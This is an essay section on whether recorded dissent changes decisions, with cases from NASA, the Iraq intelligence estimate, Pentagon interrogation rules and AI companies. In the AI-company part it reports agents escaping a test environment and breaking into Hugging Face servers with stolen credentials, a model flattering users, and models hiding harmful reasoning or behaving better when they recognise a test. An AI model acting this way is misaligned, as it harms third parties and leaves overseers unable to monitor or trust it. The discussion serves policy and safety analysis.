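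Even with a complete record of the warnings before safe flights, it would be hard to judge which were right. Ray objected to the joint before the first shuttle flight, and Challenger was lost on the 25th. Someone who checked after each flight would have counted him wrong 24 times. He could still have been right about the danger, because if the joint had a 1 in 25 chance of causing a disaster on each launch, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was about 38%.

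Another reason successful warnings are easy to miss is that when NASA fixes a fault because an engineer objected, there is no accident to investigate. According to the 2007 course, dissenting opinions improved safety in "numerous" cases, but the course names none. Even with a list of such cases, researchers would also have to count the objections that delayed sound flights, as Heimann's work on NASA implies.

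Researchers could begin with the readiness certificates for all 135 shuttle flights and record every refusal to sign and every handwritten reservation. The shuttle had only two fatal accidents, too few to show whether such objections predicted disaster. Lesser damage would be a better measure, since engineers inspected the seals and the heat-resistant tiles after most flights. If flights with written objections came back with more of the damage the objectors had feared than other flights did, that would be good evidence that the objections helped predict damage. An AI company will also have few disasters to learn from, if any, so it should record which smaller failures each objection predicts and check whether they happen after release.

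## Recorded dissent in intelligence and military decisions

The officials who approved Challenger's launch did not know that engineers had objected to it. When agencies disputed US intelligence on Iraq in October 2002, by contrast, their dissents were in the document that members of Congress could consult before voting on war, and at least some reached the president. The United States still invaded Iraq five months later, and the dissenters turned out to be largely right.

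### Three dissents on Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgment on a question. An agency that fails to persuade the others can add its dissent to the text. In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

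The nuclear judgment depended mainly on aluminium tubes. In 2001, the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 of them. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to make material for a bomb. The Energy Department, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for ordinary rockets. It found that Iraq had been making 81-millimetre rockets for years from tubes of the same alloy and dimensions.

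The table shows the main dissents and what happened to them in the unclassified white paper that the director of central intelligence published the same month.

| Who dissented | What they disputed | Place in the estimate | Treatment in the white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's intelligence bureau | The evidence for a revived nuclear programme was inadequate, and the tubes were probably for artillery rockets | A box at the end of the key judgments, with a pointer in the opening paragraph | No account of the first point; "some" specialists doubt the tubes |
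| Energy Department | The tubes were probably not for the nuclear programme, though Iraq was reviving it | A sentence in brackets in the key judgments | "Some" specialists doubt the tubes |
| Air Force intelligence | Iraq's new drone was mainly for reconnaissance, not for spreading chemical or biological agents | A note in the key judgments | Left out |

The State Department's bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". That comment was on page 84, in an annex, 60 pages after the claim it disputed.

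The presidential WMD Commission reviewed the estimate in 2005. Its *Case Study* reports that inspectors who searched Iraq after the invasion concluded that it had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons capability after 1991, and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. On drones, the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that the Air Force had described the evidence more accurately than the majority.

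Even the best dissent was only partly right, since the State Department's bureau still thought Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort. The key judgments contain no dissent from another false claim, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### Who saw the dissents

Readers of the white paper could not tell that the Energy Department was among the "some" who doubted the tubes, or that the Air Force, the agencies' main authority on drones, disagreed about the drone. The editors also removed an admission that the agencies had little specific information on Iraq's chemical stockpile, and cutting phrases such as "we judge" made assessments look like facts.

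The officials responsible gave the Senate committee mundane reasons for these changes. One had told his staff to avoid "we" because he did not know which body would publish the paper. Others said they never disclosed disputes between agencies in public documents, because Iraq might learn that rockets were a believable cover story. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, suspects a political motive. A draft of the white paper existed in July 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate, and he argues that the analysis was adjusted to suit the case for war. Both official inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Whatever the motive, an editor can remove a dissent from a summary without addressing the reasons for it.

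Few legislators read the full 92 pages, which they could see only in a secure room, as PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* explains. By The Washington Post's count in 2004, at most six senators and a few House members read beyond the five-page summary. In 2007, 22 senators told The Hill that they had read all of it before voting (*Few senators read Iraq NIE report*). Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that this number is inflated, because by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read it. The Senate committee's staff say that no record exists of who read it. The Senate voted 77 to 23 and the House 296 to 133 to authorise force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*.

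Few senators read the full estimate, but that probably explains less about the vote than its critics suggest. Apart from the doubt about African uranium, the main dissents were in the key judgments at the front. Senators who read the whole document also disagreed about what it meant. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, found the estimate full of dissent and voted against the war. Pat Roberts, another member of the committee, said the same document had convinced him that Iraq had the weapons.

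National Journal (2006) reported that President Bush learned from a one-page summary that the State and Energy departments disagreed about the tubes. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said that he was unaware of the dispute. She and other senior officials continued to cite the tubes in public without mentioning the disagreement.

### Why the dissents changed so little

Probably the most important reason is that the dissents did not cover enough. A senator who accepted all of them would still have believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, wanted nuclear ones and was hiding its work from inspectors. That was enough for many supporters of the war. The dissenters objected to particular pieces of evidence, and nobody explained on the record how much of the case for war would remain without that evidence.

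The Energy Department weakened its own dissent by agreeing that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. It rejected the main evidence for this, the aluminium tubes, but accepted the conclusion partly because of reports about African uranium. The WMD Commission called this position flawed. The department's analyst denied any political pressure, but admitted that the department had not wanted to say before a war that Iraq wasn't rebuilding its programme.

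That choice affected how divided the agencies appeared. Only four of the agencies involved in the nuclear section analysed intelligence from every kind of source. They split three to one on whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but would have split evenly if the Energy Department had dissented on that question as it did on the tubes. They did split evenly on the tubes, yet the estimate described the centrifuge theory as the view of "most agencies", a count that included two agencies whose main job was to collect intelligence. Counting agencies this way gave no extra weight to the nuclear experts' opinion on a nuclear question.

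The arrangement also let one side of the dispute decide it. The estimate was formally the finding of George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, and other agencies could dissent but not outvote him. Tenet also ran the CIA, which had argued for the centrifuge theory since April 2001. He told the Senate committee that he did not learn of the disagreement until September 2002. In the year from July 2001, the CIA had written at least nine more assessments of the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not challenge them. An AI company would create a similar problem if the head of the team that built a model also ruled on objections to its release.

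Some people whom the dissent might have persuaded never saw the evidence behind it. Rocket specialists at an Army intelligence centre supported the CIA because they thought the tubes were wrong for rockets. They told investigators that they had not received the Energy Department's reports, which gave the dimensions of Iraq's existing rockets. The WMD Commission thought the specialists should have found out those dimensions themselves.

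A simple check could have largely settled whether Iraq's tubes were for rockets or centrifuges. Iraq had probably copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002, on the grounds that it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges. Like the engineers who wanted images of Columbia's wing, the officer was asking only for more information.

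By then, the CIA and its allies were treating almost any fact as support for their theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called the explanation a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had shifted the burden of proof, in effect demanding evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons. Thiokol's managers had done much the same when they expected engineers to prove that Challenger would fail.

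Haste made things worse but probably did not decide the outcome. Estimates typically take three to six months, but the agencies produced this one in under three weeks, without the usual outside review. A State Department analyst who disagreed with the judgment on drones blamed the speed of the process for his not joining the Air Force's dissent, so the record understated the disagreement. But the Senate committee concluded that more time would not have corrected the basic errors, because the agencies shared the assumption behind them. The agencies also had ways to challenge that assumption, including devil's advocates, but did not use any of them.

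A formal dissent can make it easier to leave a dispute unsettled. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) concluded that the estimate had formalised the argument over the tubes without resolving it. One Energy Department analyst told the Senate committee that the result was fair because the department had got its position into the text. His view was reasonable, since an estimate is supposed to show where agencies disagree. But each side could regard the matter as closed, and nobody had to find out who was right before the invasion.

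### The lawyers and the interrogation rules

Written objections had more effect on the Pentagon's interrogation rules, at least for a time. In October 2002, commanders at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp asked to use harsher methods on prisoners, including stress positions and simulated drowning. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, asked the armed services for comments, and lawyers from all four raised serious legal concerns in writing. The legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff began a fuller review. She later testified that the chairman told her to stop, at the request of the Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes. Haynes then recommended most of the methods in a one-page memo that did not mention the services' concerns. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the recommended methods on 2 December.

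Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, heard later that month that interrogators were abusing prisoners. He complained to Haynes in person twice, without result. On 15 January 2003, he sent Haynes a draft memo describing the methods as at best cruel and at worst torture, and said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld had suspended them. Rumsfeld suspended the methods the same day.

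Mora had already made his main arguments in conversation. His memo added the threat of a signed record that would make it hard for anyone to claim ignorance later. This is good evidence that such a threat can change a decision, though other lawyers were also complaining and may have contributed. It also shows why counts of formal objections can mislead, since the memo worked before Mora signed it.

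Rumsfeld then asked a working group to review the methods. The Justice Department advised that the president had very wide wartime powers, and the group had to treat that opinion as authoritative. In February and March 2003, the services' senior uniformed lawyers objected in writing, warning that interrogators could face prosecution and that other countries might treat captured Americans the same way. The group completed its report without showing Mora the final version, and he believed for about a year that the Pentagon had abandoned it. In April 2003, Rumsfeld approved 24 methods, leaving out the most extreme ones Guantánamo had requested. The objections may have helped shorten the list, but the Pentagon still relied on a legal theory that the lawyers thought was wrong.

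The memos became more useful after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq appeared in 2004. That July, Mora sent the Navy's inspector general a 22-page account that reached the press in 2006. Senator Lindsey Graham published the uniformed lawyers' memos in 2005, while Congress was debating a ban on cruel treatment of prisoners, which it passed that December. In 2008, a Senate inquiry used the services' comments from November 2002 to show that the Pentagon had received warnings before Rumsfeld first approved the methods. The documents helped to assign blame and gave legislators expert arguments for changing the law.

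In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want such lawyers to be roadblocks. Military lawyers may still object, but they now have more reason to be careful about doing so.

### Non-concurrence and the duty to obey

The services submitted their comments in November 2002 through the military's routine procedure for staff work. An officer who drafts a proposal circulates it to the offices it affects, and each replies that it concurs, concurs with comments or does not concur. The drafter tries to resolve any non-concurrence. If that fails, the drafter usually sends the objection up with a written response, so the commander can read both before signing.

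The procedure protects a decision only if the commander bases it on the package that the objectors saw. In 2002, the lawyers' comments went to the Joint Staff, but Rumsfeld based his decision on Haynes's memo. An AI company could bypass a careful sign-off system in the same way if its chief executive approved a release from a separate briefing that left out the reviewers' objections.

The law protects dissent more directly at the top of the armed forces. Since 1986, any member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has been able to submit advice that differs from the chairman's, and the chairman must present it to the president or the defense secretary at the same time as his own.

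Once a commander has decided, officers must carry out a lawful order even if they think it is a mistake, and must refuse one that is clearly unlawful. Most serious disputes about strategy concern orders that are lawful but possibly disastrous, and officers disagree about how to respond to them. H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) criticised the Joint Chiefs for failing to confront President Johnson over Vietnam. Gregory Newbold, a general who left the Joint Staff in 2002 partly because of the plans for Iraq, wrote in 2006 that he regretted not challenging those plans more openly.

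Some officers therefore defend resignation in protest. James Dubik, a retired general, argues that it can be right in rare cases, because officers remain morally responsible for how their leaders use the lives of soldiers. The political scientist Peter Feaver thinks such resignations would do more harm than good. He argues that if generals could threaten to resign, presidents would choose them for loyalty and wait longer to tell them about plans, so presidents would hear less honest advice. Generals should defer to political leaders because voters chose those leaders, so Feaver's argument applies less well to AI companies, whose chief executives are not elected.

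A military dissent channel, similar to the one for diplomats, would let a junior officer's warning reach senior leaders without a resignation or a leak. But commanders need subordinates to carry out orders quickly, and people would doubt the motives of an officer who filed a dissent and then carried out the plan badly. These objections are weaker for plans that take months to prepare. A channel could accept dissents on such plans until the commander decides, and afterwards only when new evidence appears.

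### Israel's devil's advocates

After the war of October 1973, Israel's military intelligence service created a permanent unit to argue against its own analysts. Egypt and Syria had attacked by surprise, and an official inquiry blamed senior intelligence officers for continuing to believe that Egypt was not ready to fight. The small unit is known by an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff look for evidence against the prevailing assessment and can send papers to senior decision-makers without the approval of the analysts they criticise.

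This design solves two problems that affected the Iraq estimate. Somebody has to look for the opposite case even when everyone agrees, and the head of the analysis department can't block the resulting paper. But readers know that the unit exists to disagree, which makes its papers easier to discount. The laboratory experiments described earlier found a similar weakness in assigned critics.

Little is known about how often the unit was right before October 2023. Its papers are secret, and there is no public count of its warnings, how many proved correct or how many changed decisions. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli media have reported that in the preceding weeks the unit's head had warned in writing that Israel's enemies might start a conflict. If so, the unit did its job, but its warnings did not prevent the attack. Commanders could not have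 learned from such a general warning where or when to expect one.

An ordinary analyst gave a more specific warning. According to The New York Times, she wrote in July 2023 that a Hamas training exercise closely matched a plan for invading Israel that the army had already obtained. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Her dissent was sincere and backed by detailed evidence, but she had less access to senior leaders than the unit whose job was to disagree. An organisation with such a unit could require it to take up warnings like hers.

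### What the opened files leave out

Like the warnings before the shuttle accidents, these dissents are public because something went wrong. Formal dissents in other intelligence estimates have been badly mistaken. In September 1961, a US estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented, saying there were about 50. The Soviet Union had only a handful, so the Air Force's figure was much further off than the majority's, which was also too high. The Air Force also stood to gain from a high count, since a larger Soviet force would have justified more American missiles and bombers.

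Someone who had read only the Iraq file might conclude that leaders should listen to dissenting agencies, but the missile file alone might lead them to the opposite conclusion. The US government has declassified many Cold War estimates, including ones that never caused a scandal. For questions that later evidence has settled, researchers could record every dissent in these estimates and count how often the dissenter was closer to the truth than the majority.

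As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the arguments that dissenters won would not appear in the finished documents, because an agency that gets the text changed has no reason to add a dissent. Researchers would have to compare the drafts to find those arguments.

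## What happened when staff of AI companies objected

AI companies have no declassified archives, so outsiders learn about internal objections mainly from leaks, company statements and former staff. As a result, the known cases are heavily skewed towards disputes that ended badly.

### Google's chatbot and OpenAI's rushed tests

In March 2023, two Google reviewers recommended in a written risk assessment that the company not release Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. The New York Times reported in April that Jen Gennai, who led their group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks before the document went to senior managers. Gennai disputed this, telling the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks. Google released Bard in March as a limited experiment and said the internal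 debate was a reason for the limits.

By either account, the reviewers' recommendation seems to have gone no further than their manager, much as Thiokol's one-page chart left out the warning about cold.

Staff at OpenAI told The Washington Post that the company had pressed them to finish safety tests of a new model, GPT-4o, in about a week to meet a launch date in May 2024, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful but that it had not cut corners. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the company was rethinking its approach. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, also resigned in May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

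Any extra time testers gained from these complaints didn't last. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had days to examine models, compared with months for an earlier one. OpenAI said it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. Their case relied partly on the complaints about rushed testing. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

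### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company started withdrawing the update three days later. Its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery, its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the update liked it. OpenAI chose not to hold back the update on its testers' impressions alone. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call", it wrote afterwards. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for the model's manner had found this version too eager to please, but that OpenAI had given more weight to figures showing users were more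 likely to come back.

This is the clearest known case of an AI company overriding a correct internal warning, because nobody disputes the main facts. Like Thiokol's engineers, the testers could not quantify their concern. But OpenAI could have written a test for flattery in a few days, and keeping the old version in service until then would have done no great harm.

OpenAI said it would change its procedure so that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for flattery, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. The changes are sensible but respond to one memorable failure. OpenAI did not say how often testers had found something slightly off in updates that turned out to be fine, so it is unclear how much weight their doubts deserve. The best evidence that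 the new procedure works would be a later update delayed because of testers' doubts.

### Anthropic's published critics

Anthropic has tried inviting written criticism and publishing it. In October 2025, it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when writing began, was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two reviews with it, one by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

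The internal team could read everything, including passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team checked the facts and repeated much of the analysis, and calls its review basically a critique. The team disputed some of the report's framing but accepted its conclusion. Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern, and that they preferred to publish with some disagreements unresolved rather than wait for consensus.

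An earlier draft of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so Anthropic's revisions and answers must have dealt with at least 11 of the original 23.

Anthropic found a serious mistake after a question from METR. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic relied partly on that text to detect bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down harmful reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out and still act on it. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. In the final version (Anthropic, 2025), the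 company concedes that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and adds that it has moved away from this in newer models.

In a passage quoted in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked. The internal team had at least as much access as METR, so its review was evidently not enough. People inside a company may not think to question what a colleague has told them.

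METR's three remaining significant objections were:

- A model might conceal bad goals without ever having to write about them, especially after training that discouraged it from doing so.
- Opus 4 might recognise that it was in a test and behave better, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less reassuring.
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as tampering with safety research.

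METR also tried to find out whether staff shared the company's view. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, but METR interviewed only one employee, who mostly confirmed what the company had told it. When METR asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, Anthropic said it had received no reports that it had broken its own policy on sabotage risks. That answer does not cover staff who merely thought the argument was weak. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

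None of these objections could have affected the release of Opus 4, because Anthropic released the model in May 2025 and did not send reviewers a draft of the report until 20 August. It published the report on 28 October, after releasing two newer models that the report did not cover. Its policy did not yet require such a report, and Anthropic says the edits it made after review clarified the situation and were not meant to introduce new safeguards. The reviewers improved the report and probably the training of later models.

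The practice continued for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the internal team wrote another review and shared a draft with METR. Anthropic again planned to publish its own report shortly after the launch. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer advising before a release can't use.

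Anthropic gave the internal team the same access to the unredacted risk report for its next model, Mythos Preview. Under the current policy, staff comments on a Risk Report go to the decision-makers and directors. It is less clear whether Anthropic also published a separate critique in August.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. It disclosed that for eleven months the company's filters against biological weapons had not covered about 50,000 people who were giving feedback on its models. A company that publishes this is probably not hiding every awkward comment from staff, but outsiders can't tell whether an internal reviewer pressed for any of these disclosures.

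In November 2026, METR criticised the August report for understating how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A few days later, Anthropic said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's estimate was for October, so later data may explain part of the difference.

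Anthropic's researchers use these models every day and were well placed to notice the acceleration in August. They may have agreed with the report, disagreed without writing it down, or objected and been overruled. The company would need a different remedy in each case, and only someone who can read the reviewers' comments can tell which. In both 2025 and 2026, an outside evaluator corrected a claim that had passed internal review, which suggests that internal objections work better when an outsider can read them and ask follow-up questions.

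### The petition for slower development

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up.

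Some of what the signatories wanted later happened. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that executives at some of the top companies joined the calls for a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators much more access to the company. But the break-in that provoked the petition also alarmed executives and politicians directly, and they might have taken these steps without the petition.

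Some researchers told Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill for independent audits in California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives now regarded some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it.

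Neither Curi's sources nor the researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed say that staff objections led the company to hold back a training run that summer. One of those researchers, Jasmine Wang, had co-led OpenAI's work on the safety documents that it wants to require for such runs. If staff did influence the decision, they may have done so through their ordinary work.

Top AI researchers can put unusual pressure on their employers because they are hard to replace. Curi mentions pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an investor who thinks chief executives must embrace regulation to keep such people. This power has little to do with who is right, so a junior evaluator with good evidence has much less of it than a famous scientist with a vague worry.

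Collective pressure does not always favour caution either. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he was not consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 staff threatened to leave. Altman was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### The president's political donation

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules for AI. The group said the couple would give the same amount in 2026. Some staff openly criticised the donations as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said he had given the money in a personal capacity.

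*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages about the dispute. On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a blog post on the subject for staff. In the published version, OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days after the post appeared, Brockman told staff that he felt "terrible" about how much the group had distracted them and that he had no plans to give more. This became public only at the end of September.

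The timing leaves some doubt about what changed Brockman's mind. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, notes that Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March and had not received it, so Brockman may have been hesitating well before June. A rival political group credited pressure from both inside and outside the company. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, emphasises the public backlash against Leading the Future. But some of the backlash she describes came after Brockman's message, including a letter from about 100 Democratic campaign workers in September. OpenAI staff also pledged more than $200,000 to the rival group after the message, in July.

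Staff pressure probably mattered, since Brockman mentioned its effect on the company. However, he was writing to the people who had complained, and had reason to tell them that they had been heard. The concession was also easy to make, because keeping the money cost OpenAI nothing and left Brockman $25 million better off, whereas delaying a major model could cost the company far more than that.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

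Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. At least two current Anthropic employees and Senator Bernie Sanders publicly agreed with him, and Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Anthropic did not immediately respond, though it had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

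The companies had already started on the changes that followed Coxon's resignation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a response to incidents in which its own models had broken into real computer systems, appeared eight days before he resigned. Altman made his promise to outside evaluators four days after the resignation, following a step that Anthropic had already taken. Coxon drew attention to the subject and may have added to the pressure on both companies.

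His objection was to the whole race between the companies, so Anthropic could not have satisfied him by reversing any single decision. The same was true of Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril. Resignations of this kind also leave the company with one fewer internal critic. Coxon can no longer see Anthropic's test results, comment on its next Risk Report or notice when a colleague's warning goes missing.

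### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. The company said at the time they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

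Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The following accounts of the dismissals come from their letter and their posts on X.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
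|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR; nobody gave him details or anything in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed; board members and top executives knew of his work |
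| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Colleagues apparently suspected Korbak, Wang and Balesni of the leak. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

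Balesni called the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext. In a post on X reported by Chan, he said he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances. She thought the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

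OpenAI rejects all of this. On 9 October it said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct, which it did not connect to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, which the company gave to NPR, that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

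OpenAI has not said publicly exactly what each person did. It may have good reasons, since employers seldom publish the details of a dismissal and the information may be secret. But a company with a weak case would have just as much reason to stay quiet. The two sides seem to disagree more about the rules than about the events. The researchers don't deny talking to outsiders or opening the email, but they say they stayed within the norms of the time, while OpenAI says its policies were clear. An independent investigator with the policies, the messages and their dates could probably resolve much of the disagreement.

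Neither side says that a formal objection to a release led to any of the dismissals, so they are weak evidence about what happens to people who use a dissent channel. The dismissals could still discourage colleagues from objecting, since they don't know what conduct was considered grounds for dismissal.

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company and not develop models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They also recommended that it support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules about what staff may share. The research leader strongly agreed with these recommendations in their memo.

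In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded evaluators, including METR. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not. The letter may not be the reason, since Altman had promised the arrangement before the dismissals. Written rules on what staff may tell the evaluators would be better evidence that the letter had an effect, because Korbak's complaint centred on the lack of such rules.

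### What each kind of objection changed

The table groups the cases by the form of the objection. The last column gives the estimated likelihood that the objection caused the change.

| Form | What changed | Did the objection cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private objection before a release (Bard, GPT-4o's 2024 tests, the flattering update) | All three releases went ahead, Bard's with limits; OpenAI later changed its release procedure | Partly for Bard's limits, if Google's account is right; the public failure of the update did more than the testers' warning to change the procedure |
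| Invited written review (Anthropic) | The text of the risk report and the training of later models | Yes for METR's questions, by Anthropic's own account; unclear for the internal team |
| Collective pressure (the petition, criticism of Brockman) | Brockman's donation and perhaps OpenAI's position on regulation | Probably for the donation; uncertain for regulation |
| Resignation (Leike, Sharma, Coxon) | Public attention and, after Coxon's, a senator's promise of a bill | Yes for the attention; no clear effect on any company decision |

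Private objections look ineffective in this comparison, partly because, as at NASA, an objection that succeeds leaves no failure to investigate. Petitions and resignations are public from the start, so outsiders see nearly all of them, including those that achieve nothing.

Different forms of objection also suit different questions. Staff won the argument about Brockman's donation, which anyone could understand and which was already in the news. They could not easily have organised a petition about whether an update felt slightly off, or about how training had affected a model's written reasoning. Those questions depend on details that few people know and that companies want to keep secret, so an objection has to succeed in private to succeed before the release. The people who doubted the GPT-4o update had the right information and gave it to the company in time, but nothing obliged anyone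 to investigate their doubts before releasing the update.

OpenAI and Anthropic could correct much of the bias in this record by publishing how many releases they delayed or changed after a staff objection, and how many they went ahead with anyway. They could do this without naming the models or the people. Until they do, the lack of a public case in which a recorded objection stopped a release is only weak evidence that it has never happened.

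## What company policies and laws require

The testers who doubted the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users could now raise their concerns through a formal channel. Someone would have to review the concerns but would not have to decide whether the testers were right. No leading AI company has published a policy that promises such a decision, and most of the relevant laws protect staff only when they report a broken rule or a serious danger.

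### Anthropic

Anthropic says version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December. Under this version, staff comments on a draft Risk Report go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but nobody has to answer them.

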